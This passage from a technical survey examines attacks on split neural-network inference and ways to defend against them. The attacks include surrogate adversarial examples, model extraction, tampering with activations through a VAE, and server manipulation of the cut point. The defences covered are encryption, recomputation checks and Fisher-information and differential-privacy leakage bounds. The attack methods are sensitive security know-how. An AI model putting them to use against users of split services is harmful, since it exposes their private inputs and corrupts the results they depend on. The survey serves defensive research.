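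A more serious limit is that the training formula compares f1(x) with g1(x) for the same image x, so the attacker needs images paired with the activations they produced. Someone who only listens to the link doesn't have those pairs. The method suits a customer of a split service much better, who can submit their own images and might want to mislead a system that other people depend on. The surrogate also trained on images from the same collection as the victim models, and an attacker targeting a private factory camera would struggle to get similar images.

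An attacker who extracts the layers stored on the device has less need for a surrogate. In *Edge-Only Universal Adversarial Attacks in Distributed Learning*, Rossolini, Baldi and colleagues (2026) used only those first layers to make universal perturbations, which are single patterns of small changes that cause errors on many different images. A provider can therefore be vulnerable to this attack even if f2 stays secret.

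### Copying the model itself

Fooling a network takes only a rough imitation. A thief wants a copy good enough to use in place of the original.

Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2021), in *UnSplit*, attacked split training, in which a client and a server train the two parts of a network together. The attacker was the server, which knew the design of the client's layers but not their weights, had no similar images and could not submit queries. For each activation it received, the server searched for an image and a set of weights that would produce a matching activation. It adjusted the image with the weights fixed, then the weights with the image fixed, and repeated these steps until the activations matched.

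Many combinations of input and weights can produce the same activation. If a layer multiplies one number by one weight and outputs 6, the input could be 3 and the weight 2, or the other way round. A smoothness penalty on the image and knowledge of the layer design make some combinations more likely, but they do not guarantee that the attacker finds the true weights. The copied model still worked well at the shallowest cut, with one layer on the client. It classified 97.45% of handwritten digits correctly, against 98% for the original, and 86.11% of small clothing pictures, against 88%. These were small networks and the server already held almost all of each model, so the result shows the risk of hiding a single layer but is weak evidence about a device that runs twenty.

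Later attacks require less knowledge of the model. *Oops!... They Stole it Again* (2025), an overview of attacks on split learning, describes a "pseudo-client" attack in which the attacker doesn't need to know the design of the client's layers. For inference, according to Yousefi and colleagues, the attack in the 2025 conference paper *Adversarial Autoencoder based Model Extraction Attacks for Collaborative DNN Inference at Edge* exploited insecure partitioning to reconstruct both the input data and the victim model.

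Hiding the activations would not make a model safe from theft, though. According to an abstract posted by the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2025), Carlini and colleagues extracted ReLU networks using only the final label, such as "dog" or "car". Their method takes polynomial time, so the work grows as a power of the problem's size instead of exponentially, but it can still be large.

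### Changing an activation on its way

An attacker between the device and the server can also replace the activation. In the AdVAR-DNN attack, the device and server are honest, and the attacker is on the link or at a relay and knows nothing about the model. The attacker first collects activations, then trains a variational autoencoder (VAE) on them. The VAE's encoder turns an activation into a short code (32 numbers in Yousefi and colleagues' example), and its decoder can turn a new code into an activation that resembles the genuine ones. The attacker needs a separate VAE for each model and cut, which is why fingerprinting matters.

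To tamper with a message, the attacker mixes its code with the code of another collected activation and sends on the decoded result:

new code = (1 − α) · original code + α · other code

At α = 0, the message has passed through the VAE but the attacker has not altered its code. At α = 1, none of the original code remains. Yousefi and colleagues tested both settings on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes.

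| Network (normal accuracy) | Cut after layer | Accuracy at α = 0 | Accuracy at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (78.0%) | 3 | 13.0% | 3.0% |
| | 6 | 44.0% | 1.0% |
| | 8 | 36.0% | 0.0% |
| | 10 | 41.0% | 0.0% |
| VGG19 (82.2%) | 12 | 19.0% | 1.0% |
| | 16 | 50.1% | 42.5% |
| | 18 | 67.0% | 0.0% |
| | 20 | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| MobileNet (69.4%) | 20 | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| | 40 | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| | 50 | 15.5% | 0.0% |
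| | 63 | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The attack worked most clearly on VGG19 cut at layer 20. The server classified 78% of the VAE's copies correctly, and swapping the code reduced that to zero. About 2,000 collected activations were enough, since more of them barely raised the server's confidence in its wrong answers. That confidence varied across six examples from this cut. The server classified an orchid as a skyscraper with 96% confidence, but a person as a keyboard with only 34%.

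On MobileNet, passing the activations through the VAE unaltered cut accuracy to between 2% and 15.5%, leaving little for an attack to reduce. The VAE wasn't producing activations that the network could use, so an attacker who only wants wrong answers could get them by sending random numbers. The group's reported success rates are harder to interpret because they count all the lost accuracy, including what the VAE loses by itself. For example, MobileNet cut at layer 20 has a success rate of 97% at an attack strength of zero.

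The result at VGG19's layer 16 is harder to explain. By the formula, the server receives nothing from the original picture at α = 1, so with 100 classes its accuracy should be about 1%, but it was 42.5%. Perhaps the other activations often came from pictures of the same class, or the experiment at this layer differed in some way. Whatever the cause, the result is not good evidence that cutting there makes the network robust.

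Yousefi and colleagues conclude that deep cuts are more vulnerable to tampering, whereas reconstruction usually gets harder with depth. Their table mostly measures how well their VAE copies activations, which does improve with depth in VGG19. An attacker could also skip the VAE and send a stored, genuine activation from another picture. The server would then classify the wrong picture normally and confidently, wherever the network is cut.

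### Can the server notice?

Authenticated encryption stops this attacker. The device encrypts the activation and attaches a short tag calculated with a secret key, and the server rejects any message whose tag doesn't match. TLS does this and also numbers its messages, so the attacker can't resend an old one. Without the key, the attacker can't collect readable activations to train on.

Encrypting activations takes little computation compared with running the networks that Yousefi and colleagues tested, so their argument that small devices can't easily spare the resources for encryption is unconvincing for those networks. VGG19's activation at layer 20 takes up about 400 KB, and encrypting it would take 8 million processor cycles even at 20 cycles per byte. Running VGG19 up to that layer at its standard input size takes more than 19 billion multiplications.

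Encryption does not protect against a compromised machine inside the chain. *SHEATH*, by Asif, Kazmi and colleagues, studies this case and assumes the links are secure. The next trusted machine recomputes a few of the suspect layer's feature maps from the same input and compares them with what it received. If they differ, it discards the other maps it received and predicts replacements from the recomputed ones. In a small digit classifier, heavy random noise in one layer lowered accuracy from 98.87% to 18.43%, and the repair raised it to 97.55%.

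Recomputing one of the layer's 64 maps judged 95% of cases correctly, and recomputing ten judged 100%. But the attacks were random noise and sign flips scattered over the activation, which are easy to detect. A careful attacker who altered a single map would escape a random check of five maps 92% of the time. The check also flags any difference, which works in a simulation on one processor, but real machines often round slightly differently, so it could flag correct results. The time saved is modest, since the check takes 0.20 seconds and recomputing the whole layer takes 0.28. And if two consecutive machines are compromised, the trusted machine has no trustworthy input to recompute from.

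*Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (Yousefi and Debroy, 2026) describes a defence from the AdVAR-DNN group that checks activations as they reach the server. It uses a second autoencoder, trained on activations from a period assumed to be free of attacks. The autoencoder should reconstruct tampered activations less accurately and give them unusual codes. The detector combines these two signs with two measures of how the reconstruction errors are spread, because random interference tends to produce a few large errors, while tampering tends to produce a different pattern.

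They score the detector by AUROC, the chance that it gives a random tampered activation a higher suspicion score than a random genuine one. Guessing gives 50%. They summarise their results as up to 90%, but the figure depends heavily on where the network is cut. Under severe noise, with α = 0.8, it was 99.4% for VGG19 cut at layer 18 and 55.5% at layer 20. Under extreme noise, it fell to between 53% and 71% for AlexNet but stayed at 94% for MobileNet cut at layer 40.

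Noise may be less of a problem in practice than in these experiments, which add interference directly to the transmitted values. Ordinary network connections detect corrupted packets and resend them. Without noise, an older detector of the same general type was right 96.9% of the time and falsely flagged 0.4% of genuine activations. Checking one activation took 6.5 to 47 milliseconds on a server with a GPU, a noticeable delay in a system built for speed.

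False alarms would be the bigger problem in noisy conditions. At VGG19's layer 20 under moderate noise, the detector's balanced accuracy against the strongest attack was 85.5%. If it wrongly flagged about 15% of genuine activations, and one activation in a thousand was tampered with, every thousand activations would produce about 150 false alarms and at most one real one. The detector would also be unlikely to catch an attacker who substituted a stored activation from a different picture, because that activation is genuine.

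## How can leakage through an activation be measured and bounded?

Rebuilding a recognisable face from an activation proves that the activation leaked the face, but a failed attack proves only that one method did not work with the training data and computing time it had. Qiu and colleagues found that their generator-based attack also succeeded against NoPeek and DISCO, two defences that alter what the device sends. Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026) note in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding* that several schemes for disguising data seemed safe until an attack broke them.

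A test can also fail to find leakage because of a mistake. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy*, re-examined a series of experiments on language models split for training. In one, an indexing error had paired each activation with the next token instead of the current one, so the results did not show that the current token was safe. In another, only 4 of the 24 planned tests passed a preliminary check that they could detect leakage.

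Attack results are empirical and give a lower bound on the leakage. A proof can give an upper bound, for example by showing that no attacker's average error can fall below some value under stated assumptions. This bound covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, but it is only as reliable as its assumptions and the numbers put into it.

### The Fisher information bound

The best-developed proven claim holds only if the device adds random noise to the activation. The device sends z = f1(x) + noise, where the noise on each number is Gaussian with variance s². Many inputs could then have produced the same z, and Fisher information measures how well neighbouring inputs can be told apart from z.

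Up to a constant, the logarithm of the probability of z given x is −‖z − f1(x)‖² / (2s²). Its slope with respect to x is Jᵀ(z − f1(x)) / s². Here J is the Jacobian of f1, a table of how much each output number changes per unit change in each input number. The Fisher information matrix F is the average of this slope multiplied by its own transpose. Since z − f1(x) is just the noise, whose numbers are independent with variance s², the average works out as

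F = JᵀJ / s²

Suppose the input is a single number x and z = 2x + noise, with s = 1. Then J = 2 and F = 4. The Cramér–Rao bound, a standard result in statistics, says that an unbiased estimate of x has an expected squared error of at least 1/F, or 0.25. (Unbiased means that the estimates average out to the true x over many draws of the noise, whatever x is.) An attacker who halves z gets x plus half the noise, which has an expected squared error of exactly 0.25, the lowest an unbiased estimate can reach.

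For an image with d pixel values, the diagonal Fisher information leakage is the trace of F (the sum of its diagonal entries) divided by d:

dFIL = Tr(F) / d

and an unbiased attacker's mean squared error is at least 1/dFIL. The exact Cramér–Rao limit is Tr(F⁻¹)/d, an average of reciprocals. The reciprocal of an average is never larger than the average of the reciprocals, so 1/dFIL is a safe and cheaper substitute. A device can also use the formula backwards, choosing s to reach a target dFIL.

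Most of the computation goes into the Jacobian. Ordinary software computes it one row or column at a time, so computing it exactly for a 3,072-number CIFAR-10 picture can take up to 3,072 passes through the device's layers, although a graphics processor can run many of them at once. If s is zero, F is infinite and the error limit is zero, so the bound offers no guarantee for a device that sends its activations unaltered.

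### How dFIL compared with real attacks

Maeng, Kariyappa and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Controlling Split Layer Privacy Leakage Using Fisher Information*, applied dFIL to partitioned inference. They cut a small digit classifier after its first layer and ran an unbiased attack, whose error never fell below 1/dFIL, even when the layer sent 10,000 numbers for a 784-pixel image. The limit also held for a film recommendation model, where the attacker tried to recover the user and film IDs. The attack's success rate was very high when 1/dFIL was low and fell sharply as 1/dFIL approached 1.

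They then attacked ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at an early, a middle and a late cut, using a smoothness prior. Within a cut, the rebuilt images got worse as dFIL fell, and by 1/dFIL = 10 they were unrecognisable at all three cuts. But at the late cut the attack failed at every dFIL value, including those at which it succeeded elsewhere. So dFIL worked fairly well for comparing noise levels at one cut, but poorly for comparing the safety of different cuts.

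The value of 10 also can't be taken literally as an error, because Maeng and colleagues rescaled the pixels to a variance of about 1, so an attacker who always guesses the average image has an error of only about 1.

### Attackers who know what to expect

The Cramér–Rao bound for unbiased estimators does not apply to the attacker who guesses the average picture, because that guess is biased. In the one-number case, suppose the attacker knows that x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 0.1. Always guessing 0, without looking at z, gives an expected squared error of 0.1, well below the bound of 0.25. Nearly all image attacks that use priors are biased in this way.

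Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information*, fixed this with a Bayesian result called the van Trees inequality. It counts the attacker's prior knowledge as extra information:

average error ≥ 1 / (average dFIL + P)

P measures how sharply the distribution of inputs is concentrated. For a bell curve, P is 1 divided by the variance. In the example, the limit is 1/(4 + 10), or about 0.071, and an attacker who combines z with the prior optimally reaches it exactly. The limit holds for every attacker, but only on average over all inputs. It cannot hold for a particular image, because an attacker might happen to guess that image in advance.

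P is unknown for photographs, so it has to be estimated with a model trained on examples. That model is unstable on real pictures because they occupy a tiny fraction of all possible pixel combinations, so Maeng and colleagues first smoothed the distribution by adding noise to the images. With noise of about a quarter of the brightness range, the limit held against every attack they tried on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. With noise of about a hundredth of the range, a CIFAR-10 attack beat the limit at around 1/dFIL = 0.001. The theorem was still true, but the estimate of P had understated what the attacker could know.

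### Which directions survive

The 2023 limit can also be far too low, because it averages the information over all pixels before inverting it. For example, suppose a picture has two pixels, each independently following a normal distribution with variance 1. The device multiplies the first pixel by 10 and the second by 0.1, adds noise of variance 1 to each, and sends the results. The information about the two pixels is 100 and 0.01, so the limit is about 0.02. The best attacker recovers the first pixel almost exactly, with an error of 0.01, but learns almost nothing about the second, with an error of 0.99. The attacker's average error is therefore 0.50, about 25 times the limit.

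The 2023 formula averages 100 and 0.01 to get about 50, adds 1 for the prior, and gives a limit of 0.02. That is correct but 25 times too low. Hwang and colleagues invert first and average afterwards:

average error ≥ Tr((average F + P)⁻¹) / d

with P now a full matrix. This gives ½ · (1/101 + 1/1.01) = 0.50, exactly what the best attacker achieves. The two formulas agree only when the activation preserves every direction equally well.

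They also obtained a lower limit on the attacker's error for devices that add no noise. Suppose the layer sends only the sum of the two pixels. The attacker can recover the sum exactly but not the difference, so the average error is at least 0.50 for any attack. The limit counts only input directions that never affect f1's output, whatever the input. The directions that have no effect may differ between an image of a cat and an image of a lorry, and if none is shared by all inputs, the limit is zero.

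Hwang and colleagues estimate the average information from 256 images, and in this estimate, directions that the network ignores can have tiny non-zero values. They therefore treat a direction as ignored if its information is below one ten-thousandth of the largest value. Real attacks beat the limit calculated with a threshold of one hundredth, while a threshold of zero gave a limit that was always valid but very loose. They chose one ten-thousandth because no attack in their tests beat the resulting limit, so this version of the guarantee again depends partly on attacks having failed.

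Their third change extends the limits from squared error to measures such as LPIPS. No attack beat these limits either, but the limits were looser and barely changed as the activation shrank.

The tests covered simple linear layers and early, middle and late cuts in a digit classifier and in ResNet-18. The squared-error limits were fairly tight for linear layers and early cuts, but loose for middle and late cuts in trained networks. Hwang and colleagues suggest that depth may make reconstruction harder in ways the formula does not capture, or that their attacks may have been too weak at the deeper cuts.

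They also propose a score, the ratio to ceiling, which is the natural logarithm of the limit with no activation divided by the limit with it. The two-pixel example scores ln(1/0.50), or 0.69, and a score of 0 means that the attacker learns nothing from the activation. A score that is safe for one kind of data may be unsafe for another. CIFAR-10 pictures were close to unreadable at 0.009, but some MNIST digits were still legible at 0.005. An attacker who learns only a digit's label, which the activation must carry anyway, can already draw a good likeness, because the average of all the 7s in MNIST looks much like any particular 7.

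### Mutual information and conditional entropy

Mutual information, the number of bits by which the activation reduces uncertainty about the input, measures leakage without any assumption about how the attacker works. Computing it for data with thousands of dimensions remains an open problem, so researchers estimate it, and many of the estimators underestimate the leakage.

MINE, a popular estimator of mutual information, trains a network to distinguish genuine pairs of inputs and activations from mismatched ones, and its score is a lower bound on the mutual information. Politis and Pappas show why a score near zero does not rule out leakage. If the input is one of 256 equally likely symbols and the device sends it unchanged, all 8 bits leak, but the score is still 0 if the estimator's network outputs 0 for everything.

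An upper limit on leakage would be more useful. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026) uses one called vCLUB for language models. It needs a model q that predicts the prompt from the activation, and it subtracts the score q gives mismatched prompt-activation pairs from the score it gives true pairs. The paper states that the difference is an upper limit for any q, which can't be right. If q ignores the activation, it scores both kinds of pair equally, and the supposed limit is zero even if the device sends the prompt itself. The difference is an upper limit when q is the true distribution of prompts given the activation. But q is in effect an attacker, so a weak q can make a leaky system look safe, just as a weak attack can.

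Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization*, work with the uncertainty that remains, H(X|Z), and prove that for any attacker

mean squared error ≥ e^(2H(X|Z)/d) / (2πe)

In the two-pixel example this gives 0.10. It is valid, and closer to the true 0.50 than the 2023 limit.

To estimate H(X|Z), Xia and colleagues assume that the activations form a modest number of bell-shaped clusters, and they add known noise to the activations. The calculation is fast enough to run throughout training. However, it also needs H(X), which nobody can compute for photographs. They substitute a constant, so their estimates can rank versions of a system but can't show how large an attacker's error must be. They cut VGG11 after its second convolution and trained versions with different amounts of noise. The attack's error rose exponentially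 with the estimate, as the theorem suggests. All these versions had the same cut, so the experiment doesn't show whether the estimate can rank layers.

### Fisher-approximated Shannon information

Deng, Lu and Duan (2025), in *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Split Inference via Fisher-Approximated Shannon Information Analysis*, combine the two approaches. They define leakage as the attacker's certainty, −H(X̂|X), where X̂ is the reconstruction. Taken alone, this is an odd definition. An attacker who outputs the same grey square every time is perfectly certain, so the leakage would be infinite. Deng and colleagues avoid this by considering only unbiased attackers, the strongest of whom has errors described by F⁻¹. Treating those errors as Gaussian gives

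FSInfo = (average of ln det F) / (2d) − ½ · ln(2πe)

The determinant, det F, is the product of the information along each independent direction. In the two-pixel example it is 100 × 0.01 = 1, which corresponds to an error limit of 1.00. An attacker with a prior achieves an error of 0.50, so the limit does not hold for attackers with priors, who matter most.

The determinant is also zero if the activation loses even one direction completely. FSInfo is then minus infinity, which indicates no leakage even though every other direction may be perfectly visible. To save time, Deng and colleagues keep only the diagonal of F and shrink the images by averaging neighbouring pixels. Keeping only the diagonal also largely avoids the zero determinant.

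In a direct comparison of layers, at four cuts each in VGG-5 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, changes in FSInfo had a correlation of 0.99 with changes in the error of an inversion network. FSInfo did better than 1/dFIL, distance correlation (a general measure of statistical dependence) and an estimate of mutual information. This is the best evidence that any of these measures predicts attack success across layers, but four points per network is very few, and the type of attack dates from 2019.

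FSInfo and dFIL also depend on the scale of the activation, as Liu and colleagues' class radius does. If a layer multiplies its input by ten and the noise in the formula stays the same size, F rises a hundredfold, because the noise is smaller relative to the activation. This may be why FSInfo rose from the fourth to the fifth layer of a VGG-5 trained with NoPeek, although by the data processing inequality the later layer can't hold more information about the input. The rise is genuine if the device adds noise of that size, but comparing layers this way can mislead if it adds none.

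| Measure | Error limit in the two-pixel example (best attacker: 0.50) | Attackers covered | Evidence across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/dFIL | 0.02 | Unbiased | Three cuts; overstated leakage at the late one |
| Bayesian limit | 0.02 | All, on average | Tested on a simple first layer |
| Spectrum-aware limit | 0.50 | All, on average | Three cuts; never beaten, loose at later ones |
| Conditional entropy | 0.10 | All, on average | One cut |
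| FSInfo | 1.00 | Unbiased | Four cuts in each of two networks; correlation 0.99 |

### Differential privacy for one activation

Even a perfect limit on squared error would not rule out leakage. In the two-pixel example, the average error is 0.50 even though the first pixel has leaked almost entirely. Maeng and colleagues also point out that a large reconstruction error may not prevent property inference.

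Differential privacy covers that too, because it restricts every conclusion that anyone could draw. A device satisfies it with parameter ε if, for any two inputs x and x′ and any set of possible messages, the probability of sending a message in that set from x is at most e^ε times the probability from x′. At ε = 1, no message can be more than about 2.7 times as likely under one input as under another. (A common relaxation allows a small extra probability, δ, of breaking this rule.)

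For a database, differential privacy compares two versions that differ in one person's record, so overall statistics can stay accurate. An activation comes from a single input, so the guarantee must cover any two inputs, even images of a cat and a lorry. This restricts the server's classifier as much as it restricts an attacker. With ten equally common classes and ε = 1, no classifier can be right more than e/(e + 9), or 23%, of the time. Reaching 90% requires ε of at least 4.4, which allows a message to be 81 times as likely under one input as under another.

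The guarantee is easy to calculate and doesn't need the Jacobian or a model of the data. The device scales down any activation longer than a set length C and adds noise in proportion to C. Without the scaling, the calculation would require finding how far the network's output can move for any change in its input, which is computationally intractable for large networks. But ε can't guide the choice of cut, because the same C and the same noise give the same ε at every layer, although attacks succeed far more easily at some layers than at others.

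Maeng and colleagues compared noise set by dFIL with noise set by Rényi differential privacy, a variant of differential privacy, on ResNet-18 cut after block 4. They set both to guarantee the same minimum error against an unbiased attacker. At a minimum of 0.01, the classifier was 87.5% accurate with dFIL and 33% with differential privacy. Even at a negligible minimum of 0.00001, the figures were 93.1% and 64.6%. The exact gap is uncertain because the paper gives 4C²/ε as the standard deviation of the noise, but in the standard result it is the variance. If the code contains the same mistake, the differentially private model received the wrong amount of noise.

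Metric differential privacy, a weaker form of differential privacy, requires only that similar inputs produce similar messages, so the server may be able to tell a cat from a lorry. Someone must decide which inputs count as similar. Hwang and colleagues object that distances between inputs often have no clear meaning, particularly when measured inside a network.

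## Why does choosing the cut point at run time widen the exposure?

The experiments so far kept the cut in one place, but many systems move it while they run. Engineers call this dynamic partitioning. Neurosurgeon worked this way in 2017, and the basic calculation has changed little since. For every possible cut k, the software adds up three times and picks the cut with the smallest total:

T(k) = device time + activation size / bandwidth + server time

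The device time covers layers 1 to k, and the server time covers the rest. Engineers can time the layers in advance, so the software only needs the current bandwidth and server load. Some versions instead minimise battery use subject to a deadline. *Robust DNN Partitioning and Resource Allocation Under Uncertain Inference Time* (Nan, Han and colleagues, 2025) does this, but requires the system to meet the deadline only with a chosen probability, because a layer's running time varies between runs.

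Here is an invented network with two possible cuts:

| Cut | Device time | Activation | Server time | Total at 100 Mbit/s | Total at 20 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 10 ms | 400 KB | 10 ms | 52 ms | 180 ms |
| Deep | 60 ms | 25 KB | 4 ms | 66 ms | 74 ms |

The shallow activation is 3.2 million bits, which take 32 ms to send at 100 Mbit/s and 160 ms at 20 Mbit/s. The deep activation takes 2 ms and 10 ms. The shallow cut has the lower total latency at 100 Mbit/s and the deep cut has the lower total latency at 20 Mbit/s, with the crossover at about 68 Mbit/s. A phone that joins a faster network would therefore start sending the more revealing activation, and its owner would notice only that the app had become faster.

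In general, a slower connection adds the most delay to the largest activations, so if nothing else changes, a drop in bandwidth never moves the cut to a larger activation. But a small activation can come early in the network. Nan and colleagues' AlexNet takes in 0.574 MB and outputs only 0.18 MB after the second of its eight blocks, with 90% of the arithmetic still to be done.

Bandwidth matters much less to the choice in a language model. Every block outputs the same quantity of numbers per token, so the transmission time is the same at every cut and drops out of the comparison. If the server runs each layer faster than the device, the formula picks the shallowest cut it can. Cunningham (2026), in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, reports that an attacker recovered about 59% of tokens with two layers on the user's side and about 35% with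 eight. The extra layers barely affected the speed, since the roughly 80 ms round trip to the server took most of the time. A purely speed-based planner would give up those six layers to save almost nothing. (The 35% is probably optimistic for the user. Fan and Wang's attack, which has the model's weights, recovered nearly every token after five blocks of other models.)

Published experiments that switch cuts during an attack are hard to find. Yousefi and colleagues write that devices send information about the cut along with the activation because partitioning is dynamic, but they tested their attack at fixed layers. The case for extra exposure therefore combines measurements at fixed cuts with reasoning about what happens when the cut moves.

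### The most revealing cut on the list

Someone sending a hundred pictures over a changing connection can't know in advance which cut the software will use for each. A privacy guarantee that covers every picture can therefore be no stronger than the guarantee for the most revealing cut the software may choose.

*Safe Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Aware Edge-Device Collaborative DNN Inference* (Wang, Fan et al., 2026) reports that images rebuilt from VGG16 activations had an SSIM of 0.99 at layer 2, 0.59 at layer 8 and 0.35 at layer 14. If a system cut at layer 14 nine times out of ten and at layer 2 otherwise, one image in ten would leak almost perfectly, even though the average SSIM of 0.41 would look moderately safe.

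The list of candidate cut points often includes k = 0, which means uploading the image itself. Nan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues allow this, as did Neurosurgeon. A system that may upload the raw image can't guarantee any protection for the input, however deep its usual cut is.

A moving cut exposes more than one fixed at the deep end, but it protects somewhat better than one fixed at the shallow end whenever the software cuts deeper. The disadvantage is greatest for a camera that watches the same room all day, because one minute of good bandwidth could give the attacker a clear picture of the room. The attacker could then use that picture as a prior for every later activation and would only have to work out what had changed. This is an inference, not a measured result, but it is consistent with the way better priors have improved attacks on single images.

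### What the server has to hold

The server needs every layer after the shallowest allowed cut to be able to take over from any of them, and it needs the whole network if raw upload is allowed. In Nan and colleagues' design, the edge node (a server close to the user) stores an identical copy of each device's model. In Wang and colleagues' design, the device downloads its layers from the server before running them. Either way, the server is a white-box attacker even when the cut is deep. The same applies to servers in Petals-style networks.

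In the earlier experiments, knowing the weights helped attacks on images only a little but helped attacks on text a great deal. Cunningham's privacy analysis assumes that the cloud doesn't have the local layers' weights. He says the protection is much weaker with a public model unless the user has altered those layers.

A provider or user could limit this exposure by banning the shallowest cuts and keeping the layers before the shallowest permitted cut off the server. The server could then work backwards through known layers only as far as that cut.

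Another design trains a separate network for each cut. *BottleNet* (2019) and a companion proposal did this for speed rather than privacy. In *BottleNet*, the phone and the cloud each store only their own part of every network, and the phone pings the server while idle to choose a network. The server's layer 5 from one network therefore differs from the layer 5 the phone runs in another. But networks trained for the same task can be quite similar, so this protection would need testing.

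### Who can move the cut?

An attacker who controls the inputs to the formula that selects the cut point can influence the choice, and the server is in the best position to do this. *Towards Collaborative Intelligence Friendly Architectures for Deep Learning* (2019) describes moving the cut deeper when the server is congested, so a server that wants shallower cuts could claim to be idle.

In the invented example, this lie works only within a narrow range of bandwidths. At 65 Mbit/s, the deep cut takes 67.1 ms and the shallow cut 69.2 ms. If the server halves the times it reports, the estimates become 65.1 ms for the deep cut and 64.2 ms for the shallow one, so the shallow cut appears faster. Below about 64 Mbit/s, the same lie would not change the choice. Bandwidth affects the choice much more, and the server may control that too. In both Nan and colleagues' and Wang and colleagues' systems,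 the edge server decides how much bandwidth each device gets. It could give a targeted user a generous share, and that user's software would choose the shallow cut because it would actually be faster. Such a server goes beyond the usual honest-but-curious attacker, although it would still return correct answers.

Radio jamming tends to have the opposite effect, because interference lowers bandwidth, which favours smaller and often deeper activations. An outsider who jams a connection to steal pictures may therefore end up protecting them. Interference can still help an attacker if the device has several servers to choose from. *Fooling Edge Computation Offloading via Stealthy Interference Attack*, by Zhang and Xu, simulated a device with five possible servers, one of them compromised. The attacker added faint interference to make the other servers look worse. The device sent its task to the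 compromised server in 44% of 50 tries, compared with 10% under random interference and 12% when the attacker jammed the other servers as hard as allowed. The simulation made the strong assumption that the attacker knew the device's decision rule and the true state of the network, and it tested the choice of server rather than the choice of cut point.

The input can also control what leaves the device. In some systems, a small model on the device answers when it is confident and otherwise sends the whole picture to a larger cloud model. *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) changed each pixel value by at most 8 levels out of 255 to lower the small model's confidence, which raised the share of pictures sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%. The goal was to overload the cloud. The method is less useful for spying, because someone who can edit a picture has usually seen it already.

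### What the choice itself gives away

When the cut moves, an observer also learns something from each message about the conditions under which the device sent it, whereas a fixed cut's position reveals nothing new after the first message. In the invented example, a 400 KB message suggests a connection faster than 68 Mbit/s, and a 25 KB message suggests a slower one or a busy server.

A device's offloading choices can reveal where its user is. *Entropy-Aware Task Offloading in Mobile Edge Computing* (Sahraei Ardakani, Song and Wan, 2026) considers devices that send whole tasks to a nearby server. The most efficient policy is to send everything when the signal is good and nothing when it is bad. Signal quality depends heavily on distance, so a compromised server can estimate how close the device is. It can also compare the pattern of requests with a known person's habits to work out whose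 device it is. *Differentially Private Deep Q-Learning for Pattern Privacy Preservation in MEC Offloading* (Gan, Siew and colleagues, 2023) raises a similar concern, that an eavesdropper could infer users' habits and the length of the server's queue. A cut point chosen at run time responds to the same conditions, but nobody seems to have measured either leak in that setting.

Both papers make the device's decisions less predictable. Sahraei Ardakani and colleagues reward the device for high entropy in its recent decisions and conditions. They present a proof that this minimises the attacker's chance of guessing how many tasks the device generated, but the inequality they use gives only a lower bound on that chance. Raising the entropy lowers this bound without directly limiting the attacker's success. Gan and colleagues add noise to the decisions. If either method is applied to cuts, a device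 that varies its cut to hide its location will sometimes send a picture's activations from a more revealing layer than necessary.

Message formats also reveal information. Cunningham's system puts a header on each message with the activation's shape, a flag that separates the prompt from newly generated text, and a position for trimming the server's stored results. An encrypted connection hides the header from outsiders but not the message's length, and at about 8 KB per token, they could estimate that an 800 KB message holds a prompt of roughly 100 tokens. The system also guesses several tokens ahead to save round trips. On code, it got as many as seven right in one step, compared with an average of 1.2 to 1.3. The server could probably use the number of correct guesses as a hint that the user is writing code or other repetitive text.

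An observer can combine messages from different cuts to identify the network, since each new activation size rules out models that have no layer producing it. This doesn't always help, because some models, such as VGG19 and MobileNet, share more than one activation size.

Timing could reveal the choice even if the attacker sees no messages. In the GateDrain experiments, the small model took 1.30 ms and the cloud model 27.4 ms, so the delay before an answer would suggest which model produced it. The experiments did not include this side channel or test whether ordinary network delays would hide it.

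### Sending the same picture more than once

When the cut point moves, an attacker may see activations from the same picture at several depths. If the device adds no noise, these activations together contain no more information about the picture than the shallowest one alone. For example, layer 3's output already determines layer 10's. Sending either one repeatedly doesn't help the attacker either. A particular attack might still do slightly better with both, because no attack extracts everything. An eavesdropper without the weights also gains a matched input and output for the layers in between, which could help to train a surrogate model.

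Noise changes this. *Practical Defences Against Model Inversion Attacks for Split Neural Networks* (2021) adds random noise to the activations, and if a device draws new noise for each message, the attacker can average it away. Fisher information from independent observations adds up. So if one message limits an unbiased attacker's mean squared error to 1/dFIL, as Maeng and colleagues use it, n messages lower the limit to

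1 / (n · dFIL)

In the earlier example, the device sent z = 2x + noise and the limit was 0.25. After 16 messages, the limit is 0.25/16, or about 0.016. Averaging the messages leaves a quarter of the original noise, and halving that average gives an estimate of x that reaches the limit exactly.

For an attacker with a prior, the limit doesn't fall by the full factor of n, because the prior's contribution stays the same as messages accumulate. With the earlier prior variance of 0.1, the limit falls from 1/(4 + 10) = 0.071 to 1/(64 + 10) = 0.014, about a fifth as large. For messages from different cuts, the dFIL values add. If a deep cut has a dFIL of 1 and a shallow cut has 9, the limit is 1/9 with the shallow message alone and 1/10 with both. The deep message adds very little, as in the noiseless case, but many deep messages would eventually matter. Differential privacy weakens similarly,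 since the simplest rule adds up the ε of each message.

*CREDIT* (2026) argues that averaging is a poor strategy for stealing a model, because the thief has a fixed number of queries and needs varied answers to copy the model. That argument doesn't apply to stealing inputs, because an eavesdropper may want only one picture, and the victim's own device sends the repeats, for instance when an app retries after a lost connection.

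A device could reuse the same noise for the same input. *Diffix-Birch* (2018) describes a private database that does this for repeated questions, which stops simple averaging. It also describes how an attacker can get around this by asking many slightly different questions whose answers should add up to the same total. Each different question gets new noise, and the attacker averages the totals. Video could cause the same problem by accident, because two consecutive frames are nearly identical but would count as different inputs.

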